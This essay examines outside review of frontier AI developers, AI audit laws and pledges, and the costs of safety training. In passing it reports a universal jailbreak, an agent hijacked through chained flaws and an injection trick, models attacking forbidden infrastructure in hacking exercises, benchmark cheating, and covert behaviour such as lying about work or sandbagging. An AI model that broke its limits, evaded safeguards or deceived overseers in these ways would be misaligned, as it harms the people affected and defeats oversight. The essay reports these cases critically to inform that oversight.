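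That judgement deserves some weight because METR takes no payment from Anthropic and, by Mowshowitz's account, its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. But much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, and METR's staff had some disagreements about it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Readers can't judge whether the doubters were right without seeing that evidence.

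The headline result is also a poor test of whether METR is free to publish bad news. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors may well be pleased that its products are improving twice as fast.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public version of Anthropic's August report had been more reassuring. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that, according to Anthropic, AI made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

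*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company suspected that this was too high, but thought it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. But readers will take it as good news that a company is below its threshold, and will ask what it plans to do if they learn that it has about reached it. METR could notice the difference only because it had both versions.

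Anthropic and METR also meant different things by "twice". Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared the present with an earlier period. METR's best guesses imply a speedup from AI of about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2), or somewhat more if AI was already helping in the earlier period. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and nevertheless thought that the company had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Whether she is right depends partly on which comparison the threshold is based on.

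Sam McCandlish replied for Anthropic that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine. He defended the redactions on the grounds described earlier but said the company was still considering them. He promised a report in the coming weeks on where Anthropic stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, along with new safety and security measures. McCandlish, by then the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, is well placed to make sure this happens. Mowshowitz, who praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, suggested that Congress subpoena the company and read the full report, which would give the public a second opinion without giving competitors the details.

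### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, before its release, and found it the most capable model yet on individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. In six hours of expert red teaming, the institute also found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around a model's safeguards for many different requests. By late 2025, it had already found such a jailbreak in every system it had tested.

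OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own campaigns with outside red teamers confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. The fix may have worked, but Transformer reported that the institute was unable to test the final configuration properly. Something similar had happened with Claude Opus 4, when a reviewer found a serious fault in an early version and the company released a corrected version that the reviewer hadn't checked. A developer could avoid this by giving the reviewer who found the fault a few days to test the final version. The institute can't insist on that, because OpenAI has no obligation to follow its advice.

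The British institute found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects in simulated exercises. OpenAI restricted the model's advanced cyber abilities at release, but it already had strong reasons to do so, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the institute's findings made a difference.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a more visible effect in 2025, when it found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent. Its testers combined the flaws with a trick that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions, and in about half of their attempts they gained control of the systems the agent could reach during that session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

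### SecureBio's pilot

SecureBio usually tests models. For example, it judged that GPT-5.5 could help people solve laboratory virology problems at an above-expert level. In its pilot with Anthropic, it instead examines one chapter of the August risk report.

METR's experience with another chapter of the same report suggests that SecureBio's pilot will be much more useful if Anthropic shows SecureBio the evidence behind the chapter and the passages the company left out. A biologist who sees only the public text can notice a weak argument but can't tell that a private draft was less confident. Anthropic must also approve what SecureBio publishes, so if nothing appears, readers won't know whether the review was unfinished, whether it found nothing of interest, or whether Anthropic rejected it.

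### Which findings changed something

| Visible effect | Findings |
|---|---|
| The company changed something | Advice on testing gpt-oss; the jailbreak of GPT-5.5; the flaws in ChatGPT agent |
| The findings became public, with no clear change so far | METR's *Frontier Risk Report*; its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol; its November report on Anthropic |
| Outsiders can't see the effect | Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4; the British findings on Astra; SecureBio's pilot |

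METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report belongs in the first row if Anthropic made the revisions METR expected. The November report could also move there if Anthropic's promised measures respond to it.

The effect of Apollo's advice is the hardest to judge. Anthropic didn't release the checkpoint that Apollo had warned about, but the company had noticed the fault on its own and would probably have kept training an unfinished model anyway. Apollo may have made the repair more urgent, or merely confirmed a decision that Anthropic had already made.

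In the first row, the companies changed a test or a safeguard, and all the products still reached the public. Each finding was a specific fault that engineers could fix without giving up the product. But no single fix would address METR's findings on rogue deployments and faster research. Acting on them could mean slowing development or restricting the agents that employees rely on, which would be a much greater burden on a company than a day of its engineers' time.

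## Voluntary pledges and legal duties

METR could measure the pace of Anthropic's research because Anthropic gave it access, which Anthropic could legally have refused. A review is *optional* if the company may decline it. It is *required* if the company must undergo it but can choose the reviewer and make the arrangements. It is *imposed* if a public body can order it and decide who carries it out. For example, a yearly car inspection at a garage the driver chooses is a required review, while a brake check by police who stop the car is an imposed one.

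Most of the pledges and laws adopted by autumn 2026 leave review optional.

| Instrument | Outside review | Whom it binds | From | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Optional | Six signatories | September 2026 | None |
| California SB 53 | Optional, but companies must disclose it | Large developers | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Optional, but companies must disclose it | Large developers | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
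| California SB 813 | Optional | Auditors who want state approval | Rules due by January 2028 | Loss of approval |
| California AB 1405 | Optional | Auditors | January 2029 | Removal from the register, referral to the attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Required every year | Large developers | Audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Required with exceptions; the Commission can also impose it | Developers of the most capable models | Enforcement since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

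The three American laws on developers define a large developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

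Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also names no common auditor or testing method. A signatory could therefore claim to have complied after a brief review by a sympathetic consultant.

In February, Elon Musk dismissed safety departments as fakes. Seven months later, his company xAI promised to empower an internal team to check its safety controls. Critics can hold xAI to that promise only by embarrassing it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but it would have to show that a broken promise had misled customers about something that mattered to them.

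### Disclosure in California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a report with each new model, as well as a safety framework. They must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators were involved with the model. A company that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

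New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither law requires an outside audit.

SB 53 gives a large developer's own promises some legal force, because the state can fine the developer for breaking its published framework. If the developer promises in its framework that an outsider will test every new model, skipping the test is a violation. But the developer can remove the promise, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

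SB 813, one of two laws about auditors that California passed in September 2026, requires the state to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer might still want to, because the audit would count as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sued over harm from the model. The bill's 2025 version would have given developers immunity from civil suits over models that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Dropping the immunity was wise, since it would have made a lenient certifier extremely valuable to developers.

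AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with California's AI laws without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit, which would have better protected against auditors favoring companies they hope to join.

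### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, largely meets three of the five conditions for an independent review. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts on frontier safety. It may see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, although the company can make it read them on the premises and restrict its notes. The company pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

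It is weaker on how the auditor is chosen and what is published. The company picks the auditor and publishes the report itself, after removing trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety. The company must explain the redactions as far as it safely can, but even the state is entitled only to a redacted copy.

The auditor also examines compliance rather than the model. It must report whether the company published and followed an adequate framework and whether its internal controls work, but it doesn't have to run any tests. If a company's framework promises to test each new model for a week and to strengthen safeguards when a model passes a threshold the company chose, an auditor could confirm that the company did both even if a week was far too short and the threshold far too high. And because the audit is annual, a company could release several models between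 audits.

The Illinois law may not protect employees enough. It forbids retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the list doesn't include the outside auditor. After the dismissals at OpenAI, an engineer might reasonably hesitate to tell an auditor something that isn't in the documents. Illinois could fix this with a short amendment that adds auditors to the list.

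Illinois law covers internal deployment, which many safety policies neglect. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face breach might not have qualified, since no injuries have been reported.

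### What the European Commission can impose

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers have to evaluate these models and reduce the risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply.

The code requires qualified independent evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test the model. A company may skip the independent testing only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough in the relevant respect, or if the company has searched early and properly and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the additional uncertainty.

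Companies don't have to sign the code, and Meta refused. But Meta still has to obey the AI Act and show by other means that it does. This makes the code much stronger than the White House Accord, which is also voluntary.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents from a company. If the documents don't show whether the company complies, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The company must provide access to the model, which can include the source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

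Of the instruments in the table, only this one imposes a review on companies. However, the Commission doesn't approve models before release, so its experts may not examine a model until the public has used it for months. The Act also mainly concerns models that companies place on the European market, so the Commission may have trouble reviewing a model that an American company uses only internally.

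### A federal bill and an industry body

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would require audits nationwide. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with colleagues on July 23, 2026. Its duties vary with the size of the developer, and its sponsors want uniform standards rather than rules that differ by state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill was still before Congress in September 2026.

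Under the bill, an independent organisation would have to judge whether a developer's safety measures keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. This goes further than Illinois, where the auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its own rules. CBS News reported that OpenAI supports the audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

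In June, the sponsors had circulated a draft with audits twice a year. It would also have barred states for three years from passing new laws on how companies build AI models, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That would be a reasonable trade if the federal audits were strong, but a bad one if Congress later weakened them and left the states unable to respond. Illinois has prepared for a federal law by letting companies follow federal rules instead of its own, but only if the federal rules include audits that are at least roughly as strict.

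Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body. The signatories of the White House Accord similarly agreed to meet and develop shared standards. Companies know the technology, and a body they run could revise a test much faster than a legislature, but the companies would be writing the rules for their own products.

If companies could leave the body, its reviews would be optional, however good its standards were. Most American stockbrokers, by contrast, have to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that examines its members and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a government agency. An AI body with similar powers could make review compulsory while leaving the technical details to people who understand them.

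### The case for compulsion

A company can abandon a voluntary review when the review is about to go against its interests. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause largely because its competitors might not pause. A legal duty that also bound those competitors would remove much of that reason. Careless developers are also the least likely to volunteer for review, because they have the most to hide.

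Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which campaigns to slow AI development, told CBS News that companies probably won't take strong enough measures without government involvement. The Springfield Business Journal reported that Pritzker blamed special interests for the lack of a federal law and warned against letting "a handful of actors" evade accountability.

Compulsion works only if breaking the law costs more than obeying it. Let C be the cost of a proper audit, q the chance of a penalty for skipping it, F the fine and R the damage to the company's reputation. A company that cares only about money will have the audit done if

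C < q × F + R

Suppose the audit costs $5 million. For a first violation in Illinois, F is at most $1 million, so even certain punishment wouldn't outweigh the cost of the audit unless R exceeded $4 million. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million, and a 1% chance of paying it would outweigh the cost of the audit. Illinois therefore relies heavily on companies not wanting to be known as lawbreakers. That may well be enough for a company that sells to banks and governments, but a developer that gives its model away has less to lose from a bad reputation.

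### Objections and replies

One objection is that a law would turn immature methods into rules. For example, if a law had required a halt at a time horizon of 24 hours, the legality of GPT-5.6 Sol would have depended on how METR chose to count cheating.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification organisations, accepts that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. It supports the FRONTIER Act because the bill would have the government license competing verifiers instead of fixing a testing method. Verifiers could improve their methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable in practice.

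This answers the worry about rigid rules well, but competition creates a different problem. If developers choose among verifiers, a strict one may lose business, as the factory auditors in Gujarat could. The threat of losing a licence helps less than it seems, because catastrophes are rare and a verifier could approve unsafe companies for years before one happened. Revoking its licence then would be too late to prevent the harm. A regulator could do better by repeating a sample of each verifier's work, as the researchers in Gujarat did.

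Legal duties can also encourage box-ticking. A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise as little as possible, and an auditor who checks only those promises will find it fully compliant. The Illinois law partly addresses this by requiring companies to justify any material change in public and auditors to assess companies' internal controls. The better remedy is to have the auditor judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, as the FRONTIER Act would. Such an audit is harder to pass by filling in forms but depends more on the immature methods, so legislators can't fully avoid both problems.

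Few people can do these audits. METR's study of a single question at Anthropic took more than two months. If every large developer needs an auditor by January 2028, some may hire whoever is available.

Supporters can reply that auditors will train once companies have to hire them, and that only a handful of developers are large enough to need one. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that more rules were likely to follow California's. Accounting firms are obvious candidates, and AB 1405 already exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements under certain conditions. They are good at checking whether a company followed its procedures, which is most of what Illinois requires. But to judge whether the procedures were any good, they would need to hire biologists, security experts and alignment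 researchers, whom METR, SecureBio and the AI companies are already trying to recruit.

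## Effects on what models can do

An audit costs a company money but does not change the model. Most other safety work changes the model or the system around it, and people who complain that safety makes AI worse can mean three things. After safety training, a chatbot used by a hospital's virologists might lose skill and make more mistakes in statistics. It might refuse to answer a question about a dangerous virus, even though it still could. Or it might answer as well as before, but be released three months late and cost more to run.

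The *alignment tax* is the loss of capability, speed or money that comes from making a model safer. These losses need different remedies. A company can make a filter more lenient in an afternoon, but it may have to repeat weeks of training to restore a lost skill.

### Lost skill

The best-known early case comes from OpenAI's work on training GPT-3, which could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions, to do what users asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's attempts. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

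The resulting model, InstructGPT, did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French. The researchers greatly reduced these losses by mixing in more of GPT-3's original kind of training, and the contractors liked the answers just as much. Much of the loss apparently came from the new training eroding abilities GPT-3 already had.

Anthropic found even less harm to the abilities of large models. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that modest alignment measures did not reduce large models' performance. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to models of different sizes. Small models performed worse afterwards, but those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did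 better when given only a question and equally well when the prompt also included solved examples. Models already trained on code got better at programming.

The gain disappeared when the prompt included examples, so the training may mainly have taught the models to recognize what kind of answer was expected. Bai and colleagues also trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, so their result doesn't show that training for harmlessness alone leaves capabilities intact. The two goals conflict, and reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at judging the other, although training on a mixture of both kinds of data largely solved this.

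The question arose again with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions. In one version, called DirectRefusal, the examples contained a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. In the other, drawn from the SafeChain dataset, they contained long reasoning. They then gave the models three tests of mathematics and science and 1,000 harmful questions.

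| Version of the model | Average accuracy on the three tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but roughly halved the model's accuracy. The smaller loss with SafeChain is less certain. One of the three tests, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, and the model solved nine instead of twelve. Those three problems account for almost half of the average loss. On another reasoning model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the score on a science test by about eight points and didn't reduce harmful answers.

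Huang and colleagues called the trade-off seemingly unavoidable when a developer teaches reasoning first and safety afterwards. But their safety training was crude. Training on DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight chips, and the researchers mixed in no mathematics, although mixing in other data had worked for InstructGPT. They also defined harm broadly, and one of their example questions asked for a Spanish swear word. The experiment shows that crude safety training can badly damage a model's reasoning, but it is a poor guide to how much reasoning a frontier company's model would lose with more varied data and months of adjustment.

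The size of the tax also depends on the starting point. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

tax = Φ(model before) − Φ(model after)

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, and "before" means the model after pretraining. *SAVeR²* (2026) instead starts from the finished reasoning model just before safety training. By that measure, SafeChain cost s1.1-32B 7.1 points. Measured from the version that had not yet learned to reason, the same final model gained 15.6 points. A company that wants to report no tax can choose the earlier starting point, so the later one is fairer for judging safety training.

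Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the loss of general skill. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* proposes adjusting each step of the safety training. If L is the model's error on general material, g is the gradient of L (the direction in which L rises fastest), and d is the proposed change to the weights, then L changes by about g · d. The method removes the part of d that lies along g, which makes g · d zero. This protects general skill only approximately, because the formula holds for small steps and L is an indirect measure of the skills people care about.

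Other methods freeze the weights that matter most for reasoning, or use safety examples that resemble the model's own reasoning. *SAVeR²* selects training questions of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that a program can check. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier remedies still left a slight loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning in the safety examples gave a better trade-off, so the shortness of DirectRefusal's examples can't fully explain the damage.

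A model can reason well and behave safely. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study by Huawei researchers, compared 32 models, and the three that best resisted attacks were all reasoning models. Two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models. One of these has only 20 billion weights, while the largest model in the study has 235 billion, which suggests that training matters more than size. The comparison can't show whether safety training made these models less capable, because the researchers had no copies without it.

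### Removing knowledge on purpose

A company can also keep a model from learning dangerous things by leaving them out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without material relevant to biological weapons. This design is stronger than that of most studies of the alignment tax because the models differ mainly in the safety measure.

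The researchers searched every document for terms on a blocklist. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went directly into the training data. The strong filter removed the rest. A gentler version, only in the last phase of training, used a small classifier to check the suspicious documents and keep the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model. The researchers trained the filtered models on as much text as the ordinary one, so that the amount of training data didn't put them at a disadvantage.

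Models trained on the filtered data did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, as intended. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in common sense, text comprehension or general knowledge outside biology. However, Ouyang and colleagues mention a 2021 study in which filtering out harmful text made a model slightly worse at predicting language.

The result is encouraging for biology, but it doesn't show that filtering would leave the abilities of frontier models intact. O'Brien and colleagues tested small models, mostly with short questions, so they would have missed a loss that appears only in weeks of difficult research. Dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses. A virologist developing a vaccine may need information from the papers that the filter removed, and the model would then be less useful to her even if its average score is unchanged.

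The filtered models could still use information that appeared in the prompt, so a company could restore some of what filtering removed by giving trusted users a version connected to a restricted library.

### Wrong refusals and the cost of filters

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. A model can learn to do this in training, or a separate filter can block harmless requests that the model would have answered. The best public figures are for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on examples that a model generated from written rules about what to allow.

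Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first prototype of its filters refused too much and used too much computing power. The research paper of the same name reported that an improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 conversations sampled from real users, and added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. The extra computing power is a much bigger problem than the refusals for a company that already struggles to find enough chips.

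Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computation the system needs, mostly by examining only some conversations closely. A linear probe, the simple kind of detector described earlier, checks every conversation using numbers the model has already computed. If the probe finds something suspicious, as it does in about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier reads the conversation too. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The researchers estimate that, for an open model, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate model.

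The researchers compared four systems, including a version of the previous generation:

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

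The reduction in compute is large and consistent with the company's other figures. If the old filters added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the new system, at 3.5% of that, would add about 0.8%, close to the 1% that Anthropic reports for it on Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's announcement suggests. In the side-by-side comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and the final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The announced drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, is based on different samples of traffic taken almost a year apart.

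Cunningham and colleagues got the 0.05% figure by running the new system in the background for a month, without letting it block anything, and counting how often it would have refused. Some of those requests may have been real attempts to get help with a weapon, so the rate of wrong refusals could be lower. However, the figure leaves out requests that Claude itself declined.

A filter for biological and chemical weapons probably refuses biologists and chemists more often than its average of one request in 2,000. If they sent 1% of all requests and received all the refusals, the filter would refuse one in 20 of their requests. The researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A company could show how much this matters by publishing refusal rates for working scientists alongside the average.

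### Time

Safety work can delay a model during training, testing or release. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August 2026. At the release stage, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public for at least four months. These delays are substantial in an industry that releases new models every few weeks.

Monitoring slows training less visibly. OpenAI estimates that it takes 20% more computing power, so a six-week run would take a little over seven weeks on the same chips. The increase is far larger than for Anthropic's current filters, probably because OpenAI's monitors have to process long records of what an agent did, but OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown.

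It is much harder to estimate how much sooner a model would have appeared without safety work, because companies rarely publish their original schedules. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, but those days may not have delayed the release if Anthropic was still preparing the launch. A pause in training is less wasteful if the engineers can use the chips for something else. Caution can also save time if it prevents a withdrawal like that of the GPT-4o update.

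Delaying a release doesn't necessarily delay development. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos while the public waited. If a company keeps training and using its models internally, a late release means it loses sales and customers wait longer for access, but its research may barely slow. A pause in training does slow research, and it sets a company back further when progress is fast. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, losing one month would set the company back as far as losing two months did before.

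### Safety research that makes models more useful

RLHF is an example of safety work that made models more useful. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, as a way to convey goals that are hard to write down. When OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model the same size as GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons.

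OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that InstructGPT, which it built with techniques from its alignment research, was now the default language model for customers who used its models in their own software. Later that year OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a similar method. Bai and colleagues saw little reason to release models without such training, because people find the trained ones easier to use.

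This should reassure people who worry that companies can't afford safety, but it also leaves less time to prepare, because a useful product brings in customers and investment, which pay for larger models with new dangers. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, both well-known advocates of caution, co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

It is hard to know how much RLHF sped up progress. OpenAI wanted a model that followed instructions, so without RLHF it would surely have looked for another method. Ouyang and colleagues tested two existing alternatives by training GPT-3 on public collections of tasks with instructions. InstructGPT, which used RLHF, won 73% of comparisons against a common baseline, while the alternatives won 27% and 30%. RLHF was clearly better than those two methods in 2022, but a company with OpenAI's resources might have improved them within a year.

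Withholding such research wouldn't obviously be safer. In tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% compared with 41%), which made it both a better product and a more honest model. Safety research can also make safeguards cheaper to run. For example, interpretability research led to the probe that cut the cost of Anthropic's filters.

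### Safety scores that track capability

If the same work can improve both safety and skill, a company can present an ordinary improvement in skill as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily this could happen by checking whether more capable models also score higher on safety benchmarks.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put every test on the same scale, then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of tests that best captured how the models differed:

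capability of model i = w₁z₁ᵢ + w₂z₂ᵢ + … + w₁₂z₁₂ᵢ

Here z₁ᵢ is model i's rescaled result on the first test, and w₁ is that test's weight in the combination. The combined score alone accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

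| Benchmark (higher score = safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS: recognising what is morally acceptable | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench: giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval: treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |

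For comparison, the average correlation between two of the tests of general ability was about 0.68, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA measure capability as well as many tests designed for it. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability. They also found that scores on those benchmarks correlated highly with the computing power used in training, so a company could raise its scores just by building a bigger model.

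The negative correlations are as important. More capable models knew more that could help with weapons and were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The jailbreak figure is weaker evidence because, with only 26 models, a correlation between about −0.39 and 0.39 could easily be chance. Several models also came from the same families, so the effective sample is even smaller. A low correlation with capability also doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would have one too.

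A model with fewer misconceptions is better whatever the reason, and a hospital choosing a chatbot needn't care whether its honesty came from safety research or from more chips. But the reason matters when a company claims that its safety work is keeping up with the danger. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve. A capable model may still need some safety work before it uses what it knows, so a high correlation is a reason to ask for more evidence rather than to dismiss the work.

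The correlations are compatible with the alignment tax, because they compare different models, while the tax is a drop in one model's performance after safety training. Larger models could be both more skilled and more truthful than smaller ones even if safety training lowered each model's scores by a few points.

The same difference suggests checking a claim of progress by comparing models of the same design before and after training. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT, which gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, so a larger model can't explain the gain. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is also useful for comparing two training methods on one model. Across models, though, it had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, so a company that used it to compare this year's model with last year's would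 mostly be measuring which one was more accurate.

System cards often make this second kind of comparison. In the hacking exercise described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked forbidden infrastructure, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be more inclined to respect the limits, but it is also a stronger hacker and may have had less need for an easier target. OpenAI could help separate these explanations by reporting how Astra behaved in the runs where it failed to break into its assigned target.

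## Effects on risk

Even if OpenAI could show that Astra respects limits better than Sol, the result would only describe how the two models behave in a test. Safety work protects people only if a test detects a problem, the finding reaches the decision-makers, they act on it, and their action reduces the harm.

The whole can be weak even if every step is fairly strong. Take the coding agent that might break into a hospital's network, with figures invented for illustration. The company's tests have a 90% chance of detecting the habit. A detected problem reaches the decision-makers 80% of the time, they act on 70% of the problems they hear about, and 80% of their remedies work. The chance of preventing the break-in is

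0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.40

so the company fails more often than it succeeds. Better tests wouldn't help much. Raising detection from 90% to 99% lifts the result to 44%, while raising the share of findings that managers act on from 70% to 90% lifts it to 52%.

The 40% is also too high an estimate of what safety work adds, because an ordinary engineer might have fixed the fault anyway. If there was a 25% chance of that, independent of the safety work, then safety work raises the chance of prevention from 25% to 55%, a gain of 30 percentage points.

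Evidence about all four steps together is scarce. When government testers found flaws in ChatGPT agent and OpenAI fixed them, at least the first three steps worked, but nobody knows whether a criminal would otherwise have used those flaws. Most measurements concern the last step, and they count bad behaviour in tests rather than real-world harm.

### Training against covert behaviour

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which reports an attempt to train models not to act covertly. The researchers counted an action as covert if the model deliberately withheld or distorted important information, for example by lying about its work or doing badly on purpose. They wrote principles against such behaviour and trained OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to reason about those principles before acting.

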